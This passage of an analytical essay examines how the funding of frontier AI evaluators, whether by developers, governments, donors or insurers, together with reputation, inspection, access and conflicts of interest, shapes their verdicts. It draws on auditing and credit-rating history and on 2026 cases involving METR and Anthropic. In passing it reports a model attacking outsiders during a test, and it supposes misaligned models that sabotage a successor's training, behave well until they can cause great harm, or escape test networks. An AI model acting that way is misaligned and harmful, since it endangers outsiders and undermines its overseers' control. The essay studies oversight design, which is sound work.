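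A government's bias is harder to predict. Voters and journalists can easily blame an official who passed a system that then caused harm, while the people who would have benefited from a safe system that failed its evaluation mostly never find out. This should make officials too strict. But a government may also want its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or may be a large customer of theirs, which gives it a reason to want their systems to pass. An election can change the balance between these pressures even if the laboratory's equipment and staff stay the same.

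In the United States, the White House currently prefers that the industry find ways to police itself, according to Curi. One official told Curi that the leading companies have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they think the situation is so dire. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical overseers. It therefore wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. But the clearinghouse it proposes to accredit and assign those auditors would also be a federal body, so it could still face political pressure.

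Weil doubts that governments know enough about frontier AI to regulate it directly. The UK AI Security Institute is evidence that a government can build expertise, since it designs some of the hardest public tests of AI hacking and has published unfavourable findings about models from several developers. Public evaluators also make mistakes. The institute left internet access on in the July exercise, which let Claude Mythos 5 attack outsiders. It had no financial reason to be careless, but it also didn't have to pay damages for the risk it had created, whereas a private insurer might have had to.

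### Insurers that pay for mistakes

Weil wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm that the developer causes to others. His argument runs as follows:

1. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk collects too small a premium and loses money on claims.
2. An insurer that overestimates the risk charges too much and loses the client to a competitor.
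3. The insurer therefore profits from accuracy, and will hire experts or an outside evaluator to get it.
4. Developers will become safer and easier to inspect in order to lower their premiums.

The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge which models are safe. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. The insurer would charge more when the evidence was unclear, so secrecy would cost the developer money.

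An insurer can cover a risk without knowing its exact size, as long as it can set a price at which it is willing to bear it. Critics object that insurers have no long record of AI accidents from which to calculate prices. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had records of losses from either, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

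But the developer still chooses the insurer, and it will tend to pick the one that underestimates the risk most. Suppose five insurers independently estimate a developer's yearly claims, and their estimates are correct on average, at $50 million, with a standard deviation of $15 million. The lowest estimate will average about $33 million. Unlike a lenient auditor, the insurer that wins the contract pays for its error. When claims are frequent, insurers soon learn to add a margin. If serious AI accidents are rare, insurers may undercharge for years before they find out.

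#### Two laboratories that insurers funded

Weil's main historical examples are Underwriters Laboratories and IIHS, the highway-safety institute. Fire-insurance underwriters backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the underwriters lost money when buildings burned, so they needed honest tests. This history supports Weil's claim that insurers can build a good evaluator for a new technology. The Underwriters Laboratories mark also stayed credible after manufacturers began to pay, which suggests that an established evaluator can remain trusted when its payer changes.

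The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gives better evidence, because we can compare its ratings with deaths on the road. Car insurers fund it. Weil attributes its ratings of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians to the fact that insurers pay when drivers injure other people. Few vehicles got a good rating when IIHS introduced its small-overlap crash test, a result that carmakers would probably not have paid for, and the test's ratings predicted driver deaths. IIHS itself also found and published the test's gap in covering the passenger's side.

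Neither example quite matches Weil's proposal, in which the developer is the insurer's customer. Car insurers sell policies to car owners, and fire insurers sold them to building owners, so they had little reason to please the companies whose products the laboratories tested. The closer equivalent of IIHS would be a laboratory funded by the insurers of banks, hospitals and other companies that AI systems might harm. These insurers would lose money if an unsafe system passed, and they would not depend on the developer for business. Some cyber insurers already have a reason to fund such a laboratory, because cyber insurers have extended their policies to security failures that AI causes.

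#### Losses larger than the insurer

An insurer can lose no more than the policy limit or all of its capital. Weil concedes that insurance prices will therefore barely reflect the most extreme risks, and that the insurer has no more at stake in those risks than a paid auditor does.

Suppose a policy pays up to $5 billion. Each year the developer has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $500 million, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $2 trillion.

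| | Expected yearly cost to the public | Expected yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | $50 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophe | $2 billion | $5 million |
| Saving if the chance of an accident halves | $25 million | $25 million |
| Saving if the chance of a catastrophe halves | $1 billion | $2.5 million |

Halving the risk of catastrophe is worth 40 times as much to the public as halving the risk of an accident, but only a tenth as much to the insurer. The insurer will be excellent at judging accident risk but have almost no financial reason to look for signs of catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but $2 trillion is not extravagant, given that Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

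Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and making them liable for false ones, but an insurer bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay for a false assessment either. Weil also proposes that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do, and that the government cover losses beyond that. Sharing would raise the maximum that could be paid and give developers a reason to watch one another. A government guarantee would compensate more victims but give the insurer no new reason to be careful.

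His proposal for near misses is more promising. Courts would impose punitive damages on a developer that had nearly caused a catastrophe, in proportion to the harm that might have followed. The developer would still exist and could pay. But this works only if somebody notices the near miss and can prove how bad it might have been.

Weil also argues that many precautions, such as better security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, would reduce the risk of both ordinary accidents and catastrophes. This is probably true of the failures in the Hugging Face breach. It is less likely to be true of a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do great harm, because such a model would produce few insurance claims beforehand. Weil accepts that public oversight must cover what the premium does not, but that oversight requires a government that understands frontier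 AI, and his plan was meant to work without one.

The alternatives compare as follows, with the developer included for reference.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Likely bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Lenient | Strong in pollution audits and credit ratings |
| Pooled fund | Fund or clearinghouse | Little if fees are compulsory; lenient if developers can leave | Gujarat's reform worked as a package; untested for frontier AI |
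| Donors | Evaluators seek grants and agree access with developers | Lenient towards companies in which donors hold shares; alarmist if donors fear AI | Documented ties; no measurement of their effect on verdicts |
| Government | Government | Strict if officials fear blame; lenient if they favour national companies | Capable testing in Britain; no comparison with other payers |
| Developer's insurer | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Fairly accurate for common losses; inattentive to catastrophes | Insurance in other industries; small AI policies so far |
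| Insurers of users and victims | Insurers jointly | Strict, because they do not share the developer's profits; inattentive to catastrophes | IIHS ratings predict driver deaths; untested for AI |

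## When reputation keeps an evaluator honest

Most evaluators pay nothing when they pass an unsafe system, unlike insurers, which eventually pay claims if they misjudge a developer's risk. But evaluators may lose their reputation. An evaluator's *reputational stake* is the future income or standing it would lose if people discovered that one of its verdicts was wrong. Even a nonprofit that charges no fees has such a stake, because it may lose good staff and the support of donors and governments.

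Suppose an evaluator can gain G, once, by passing a system it should fail. Let p be the chance that the error comes to light, π the yearly income it would then lose, and d the value today of a dollar received next year. Honesty pays when

G < p × π × d/(1−d)

The last term adds up all the future years (d + d² + d³ and so on). If d is 0.9, the sum is 9, so an income of $1 million a year is worth $9 million today. Suppose an evaluator would gain $1 million by being lenient. With a 50% chance of exposure, it expects to lose $4.5 million, so leniency is unprofitable. With a 2% chance, it expects to lose only $180,000, so leniency is profitable. The break-even chance is about 11%.

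For reputation to work, people must be able to see the evaluator's error and blame the evaluator for it reasonably soon. Enough of its clients must also care about accuracy that they would leave. The table shows how the same $9 million stake can fail to keep an evaluator honest when one of these conditions is missing.

| Situation | Expected loss from leniency | Does it deter a $1 million gain? |
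|---|---|---|
| Half of errors come to light promptly | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Errors rarely come to light, or people blame someone else (p = 2%) | $0.18 million | No |
| Half of errors come to light, but 20 years later | $0.55 million | No |
| Half come to light promptly, but clients who provide four-fifths of the income don't care | $0.9 million | No |

### Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen built its reputation by refusing to please clients. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds* retells the company lore that the firm lost the chemical company du Pont as a client in the 1930s because it would not accept a generous definition of operating income. By November 2001 Andersen had more to lose than most evaluators, with 85,000 employees and offices in 84 countries, according to *Honest Beginnings*, a history of the firm.

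Yet Arthur Andersen had already approved accounts that it knew to be doubtful. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001) describes the firm's audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that Andersen regarded as a "crown jewel" client. In the 1993 audit, Andersen's team identified misstatements of $128 million, enough to cut the company's net income before special items by 12%. Waste Management refused to correct them. Andersen's senior partners approved the accounts anyway, and Waste Management signed a plan to write off the errors gradually, typically over five to seven years. In 1998, Waste Management admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by a total of $1.43 billion.

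Waste Management had capped Andersen's audit fees but let the firm earn more from "special work". Between 1991 and 1997, Waste Management's headquarters paid Andersen $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, and paid a related consulting firm about $6 million. Andersen considered its billings to the company when it set the lead partner's pay. The $7 million penalty came more than seven years after the 1993 audit and was a little over a quarter of these payments combined. CNNMoney's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001) reports that it was the largest civil penalty ever imposed on one of the five biggest accounting firms. Andersen neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

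The energy company Enron, whose hidden debts brought it down in December 2001, is a harder case to explain. The Acton Institute (2002) asked why Andersen would risk the whole firm for a client that provided less than half of one percent of its revenue. The arithmetic makes the question sharper. If an evaluator has n equal clients, strictness loses one of them for good and exposure loses them all, then honesty pays when

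p > 1/(n × d)

With 200 clients, a chance of exposure above about 0.6% should have been enough to keep Andersen honest.

One answer is that the people who made the decisions had different interests from the firm. A partner whose pay depends on one client may lose a career by being strict, while the damage from a scandal is shared with thousands of colleagues. But this can't be the whole answer, because Andersen's managing partner himself agreed to approve Waste Management's 1993 accounts. The partners may also have thought that exposure was unlikely or would do them little harm. Coffee argues in *Understanding Enron* that auditors' expected legal costs from going along with a client's misbehaviour fell during the 1990s, while the benefits rose.

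The market did punish Andersen once it was exposed. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, studied Andersen's clients other than Enron in the three days after the firm admitted shredding a large number of documents. These clients' shares fell by 2%, and shares of those audited by the Houston office, which had handled Enron, fell by 4%, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). Many Houston clients were probably energy companies too, so Enron's collapse may have hurt them in other ways.

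Some clients evidently valued a credible audit. Asthana, Balsam and Krishnan (2007) found in *Audit Firm Reputation, Auditor Switches, And Client Stock Price Reactions* that Andersen clients with the strongest corporate governance tended to leave early, and that clients' shares rose when they announced a switch. Clients with the closest ties to Andersen tended to stay longer. Changing auditors is also expensive because a new firm has to learn the client's business from scratch, as Skinner and Srinivasan point out in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*. In 2002 a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm's reputation was too damaged to attract clients, according to Shortform's *Arthur Andersen*.

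### Other income and more competitors

The credit-rating agencies also argued that they had too much to lose to be lenient. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested this argument in a formal model. In the model, reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. A likely reason is that investors believe a trusted agency, so its false ratings are the most valuable.

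It follows that π should include only income that honesty protects. This covers income from simpler products, where honest ratings sell, but not business won by inflating ratings, which the agency would lose by being honest. Mathis and colleagues offer some empirical support. They found that, other things equal, the three main agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing proportion of securities backed by risky mortgages over eight years. That fits the model, but it would also fit if the agencies had honestly underestimated the risk.

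Cole and Cooley take the opposite view in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound, and they direct their criticism at regulators' reliance on ratings. The two views are closer than they look, since an agency loses little by disappointing investors who have to hold highly rated bonds anyway.

More competition might help keep evaluators honest by letting clients leave a discredited evaluator for another, but it also reduces the profits that an evaluator can expect from staying honest. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of company bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in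 air, water and truck transport, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries where Fitch had grown by different amounts.

Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors charged and predicted default less well. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safer investments, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

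Rating shopping cannot easily explain this, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated practically every public company bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. The industries Fitch entered were not harder to judge either, since ordinary accounting figures predicted default equally well there and elsewhere. Still, Fitch did not enter industries at random, and the ones it entered may have differed from the others in ways the study missed.

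Competition does not always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the forecasts prove right or wrong within months, whereas an agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurer ratings, which became more informative when a second agency began competing with a monopoly. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the two large agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller rival, DBRS, gained share. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. So the number of evaluators probably matters less than who pays them and how soon their errors show.

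### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, the United States stopped relying on auditors' reputations alone. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) now inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it publishes reports on what it finds. Its inspectors review a sample of audits to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

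The best evidence on these inspections concerns audits of companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in their accounts. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of companies whose controls the four largest audit firms judged inadequate fell from 10.0% to 1.9%. Among companies that later had to correct their accounts, the share fell from 19.9% to 3.8%. This suggests that auditors were missing real problems, although some companies may also have improved their controls. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine these audits more closely.

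*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examined 13,933 such audits from the next four years. It compared each firm's opinions after harsher and milder inspection reports, allowing for general trends. A move from a very mild report to a very harsh one raised the predicted chance of an adverse opinion from 2.0% to 5.2%. Auditors became more likely to criticise companies whose accounts were in fact wrong, so they were not just becoming stricter with everyone. Issuing more adverse opinions didn't earn a firm a better inspection either, so firms had little to gain from faking strictness.

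Designers of AI evaluations can learn most from how inspection improved audits. DeFond and Lennox cite evidence that American audit firms do not lose significant market share after a bad inspection, and auditors say their clients take little interest in the reports, so clients' opinions probably did not drive the improvement. But bad inspections hurt individual auditors' pay and chances of promotion, and the PCAOB can punish both individuals and firms. Inspection gave the people who did the audits a personal stake in their quality, which Andersen's partners had largely lacked.

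It also means that readers have to trust the inspector. In the 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it examined at the four largest firms. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved so fast. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he notes that the SEC had replaced almost all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and that the earlier trend pointed to 14% to 17%. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed some findings, but admits that he is speculating about a confidential process.

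The audit industry's Center for Audit Quality reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a correction of the company's accounts. A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its verdict, which may still have been right.

### Why AI evaluators are harder to discipline

Evaluators of frontier AI have few potential clients. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68% of them internally, and the same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly. By the formula above, an evaluator with 200 equal clients stays honest if the chance of exposure is over 0.6%, but with four clients the chance has to be over 28%. An evaluator that takes no fees falls outside this formula, although it may still fear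 losing access to the next model.

The market for audits is about to grow. Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators will then have more future income to lose if they damage their reputations, but they will also gain more from leniency if developers choose their auditors. The law will add few new clients, since not many companies are that large.

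Errors are also hard to see. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the company's original report. No catastrophe followed, but we should expect that whether the risk was one in ten thousand or one in fifty, so the outcome is almost no evidence about METR's judgment. An evaluator that makes no overall claim risks its reputation even less. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its tests are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The statement is honest, but it means a later disaster would not prove the institute wrong.

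If a system causes harm after passing an evaluation, the evaluator can often say that it tested an earlier version or that the developer later changed the safeguards. A mistaken fail may never be discovered, because nobody learns how the system would have behaved if its developer had released it.

Reputation can also push evaluators towards alarm. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic findings about what a new model can do attract the media and the founders of AI companies, which pressures evaluators to produce more of them. This pressure counteracts leniency without making verdicts more accurate, since an evaluator might exaggerate a striking capability and still judge a paying client's security too leniently.

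Reputation should be best at keeping evaluators honest when they make narrow claims that outsiders can soon test. If an evaluator says that a model's safeguards resist known attacks, and hobbyists then break them with one of those attacks within a week, everyone can see that the evaluator was wrong.

### Raising the cost of a wrong verdict

Re-checking evaluations makes a lenient evaluator more likely to be caught, and sooner. Suppose a second team repeats a random fifth of evaluations and catches 80% of the wrong passes it examines. A wrong pass then has a 16% chance of being exposed, so an evaluator with $9 million at stake expects to lose $1.44 million by being lenient. That is enough to deter it, since leniency would gain it only $1 million. Gujarat's reform also re-checked a fifth of pollution readings. Like PCAOB inspectors, teams that re-check AI evaluations can also examine whether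 the evaluator had enough evidence. This catches carelessness and the effects of pressure, but not a flaw in a method that both teams share.

*Scored predictions* create a track record. An evaluator could give the chance that someone will publicly bypass a system's safeguards within six months, instead of calling them "adequate". A standard penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 30%, and 0.27 if it reports 5% to please the developer. One forecast proves little, but the difference becomes clear over hundreds. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, so evaluators would have to forecast more common events that might precede one, such as thefts of model weights or agents escaping a test network,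 and an evaluator who forecasts those well may still misjudge the catastrophe.

An evaluator that *loses its licence* loses all its clients, including those who don't care about accuracy. In the table's last row, where only a fifth of the income was at risk, this threat would bring the stake back to the full $9 million. The threat is weaker when there are few evaluators. The four remaining large accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, and a regulator would hesitate to leave only three. It could more easily fine a firm or suspend it from particular kinds of work.

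*Liability* adds a cost that does not depend on clients, since the victims of a negligent evaluation could sue. It would apply even to an evaluator that plans to leave the business and so has no future income to protect. But an evaluator, like an insurer, can't pay more than it owns, and the threat of lawsuits might drive small nonprofits out of the field. Liability could also encourage vague reports, because a court will find it harder to call a heavily qualified opinion negligent.

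### Does a bad evaluation cost the developer anything?

An honest verdict improves safety only if somebody acts on it. If customers keep buying and regulators do nothing, a developer can ignore an unfavorable verdict and avoid the cost of fixing the system.

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of what developers do. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each rested on empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant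 risk that the researchers had set in advance.

The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. The response also had to be proportionate. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 significant findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

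The 86% covers every finding with no documented response, including problems that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the outsiders. The sample also consists of published reports, and developers may be more willing to fix problems that an evaluator tells them about privately before a launch. The true rate of inaction is therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower. But customers and regulators see only what is public, so for most of these findings they cannot tell whether the model was fixed.

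Developers seem to think that bad results can hurt them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting was weak in the areas where negative findings could damage their reputation or attract regulation. Fear of bad publicity can lead a company to fix its model or to avoid having it tested.

Even a documented response may leave the receiver unsure whether the problem was fixed. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse and that its external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

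*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure that would close this gap. After an adverse finding, the developer would have to document what it had changed and why, and send that record to its evaluator and the body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the fix had not broken something else. Under this rule, the institute would have tested GPT-5.5's final safeguards before anyone treated the weakness as fixed.

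## Access, the right to publish and conflicts of interest

An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on the developer. It can retest a repaired model only if the developer gives it access again. METR charges Anthropic nothing, but Anthropic decides which records METR sees, can remove facts from METR's reports and could stop inviting METR.

In October, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. On a strict reading, no evaluator of a closed model is operationally independent, because nobody can study a company's unreleased models or private records without its cooperation. An evaluator's independence therefore depends largely on the terms of that cooperation.

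*Access* is what an evaluator can examine, including models, records and staff. *Editorial control* is the power to decide what the published report contains. A developer exercises some of that control when it edits the text, blocks or delays publication, or redacts particular facts. A *conflict of interest* is a relationship or financial interest that could influence an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Under METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

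An evaluation can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. METR (2026) took no payment for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR could presumably have refused, but readers cannot tell what Anthropic changed.

### Levels of access

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face breach, because that failure arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors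 cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about these procedures by questioning the model.

The arrangements of 2026 can be put in rough order of depth.

| Level of access | What the evaluator can examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Its answers and actions | METR's ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Private documents | Parts of the developer's safety argument that it does not publish | METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report |
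| Records and interviews | Internal test scores, training and staffing data, and staff | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic |
| Selected internal systems | Some unreleased models, full reasoning and monitoring records | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
| Employee-like access | Most of what the developer's own risk staff can use | Six METR employees at Anthropic, from October |

The order is only approximate, because an evaluator can have deep access to one thing and none to another. In its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR saw test scores of unreleased models but never used the models. The depth of access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is checking. Ten days of ordinary use may be enough to find out whether a model can write a working computer virus, but would not show whether the company's staff would notice if the model started writing one by itself.

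### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, in December 2025. The Forum is the group of twelve evaluation organisations that Bak-Coleman criticised for its ties to the industry. It describes the standard's terms in the subtitle as "minimum operating conditions". The standard includes a checklist, which METR completed for its report on four companies' internal AI agents.

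Two clauses of AEF-1 matter most for independence. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, including any equity that a competitor of the developer holds in it and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. AEF-1 therefore prohibits developer control but allows other conflicts of interest if the evaluator discloses them to readers.

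On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach had alarmed the field, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched a pledge by Anthropic to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what such evaluators would need:

1. *Independence.* Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and takes no payment that depends on its findings.
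2. *Several viewpoints.* Each developer should embed more than one organisation, and evaluators should be free to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. *Transparency.* Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests such as intellectual property, customers' data and public safety.
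4. *Protection from retaliation.* Evaluators need protection against hostile lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
5. *Access.* Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid private conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would get better working terms if developers agreed.

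The letter goes further than AEF-1's ban on control, since it also excludes evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. That could be a problem for large consulting firms such as Accenture. The letter still allows a flat fee, because it prohibits only payment that depends on the findings.

The first and fifth conditions are in some tension. An evaluator with a senior employee's access will spend months among the people whose work it judges, and may come to like them or want to join the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of these employees. Gyges replies that the rules for accountants would usually disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Rotating evaluators between companies would weaken such ties, but each new team would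 need time to learn how the company works.

### Conflicts that the checklist misses

After Bak-Coleman published his first essay on the Forum, people involved in the Forum pointed him to its standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest rules of medical and scientific journals and finds it full of loopholes.

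Bak-Coleman's best objection is to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can one who has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks contributors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. He gives actual cases. One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR in the autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No". Another person had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the move.

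He also objects that section 2.2 mentions only the developer under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching it. The nearest real case is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart-disease specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

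Conflicts of interest involving relatives are another gap in the checklist. In an invented example, Bak-Coleman describes a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that a harsh report would end his access. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

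Section 2.4 of AEF-1 imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, so an evaluator who hid a pending job offer would breach the standard whatever the checklist asked. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks at Anthropic is METR's own list of disclosures, which suggests that the duty worked in that case. But a general duty leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant, and people are poor judges of their own conflicts. Specific questions about the past four years, current job talks and close relatives would add perhaps half a page.

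Disclosure may also be too weak a remedy. A reader who learns that one member of the team was negotiating for a job does not know how much to discount the report. Taking that person off the team would remove the doubt, but the team would lose some expertise. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in the protocols for its pilots. Such a period normally requires people to wait before moving between the evaluator and the developer, which deals with job offers better than a checklist can.

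Bak-Coleman's last worry, that evaluators will go easy on a developer to keep their access, is different because every evaluator of a closed model has this conflict, so readers learn nothing new when it is disclosed. The September letter's protection from retaliation doesn't clearly cover it either. The letter mentions lawsuits and funding, but a developer can decline to renew an agreement and give some other reason. A contract that guaranteed access for several years or several models, regardless of the findings, would help more.

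METR's record offers some evidence that fear of losing access does not always stop evaluators from criticising developers. In its May review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the evidence for it. It criticised the size and wording of a staff survey on which Anthropic relied, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for its deepest assessment yet. This is only one case, and METR might have been harsher if it had not hoped to return. But an evaluator that cared only about access would be very unlikely to have published the survey error.

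### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models much faster has less time to find and fix problems in each one. The timing also made the report important to investors, because Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

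It is not obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A finding of rapid acceleration might attract investors, but it could also alarm regulators, and the company's chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. So a conflict of interest does not necessarily push an evaluator towards a reassuring verdict.

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's own use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

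Anthropic combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI. METR compared how fast these scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Outsiders could not have done this analysis from product launches alone.

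| Analysis | Speed of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how difficult the tasks are, and Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its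 rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October, but thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. The team was not unanimous on the main estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason for outsiders to look at more than employees' impressions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the open-ended parts of research.

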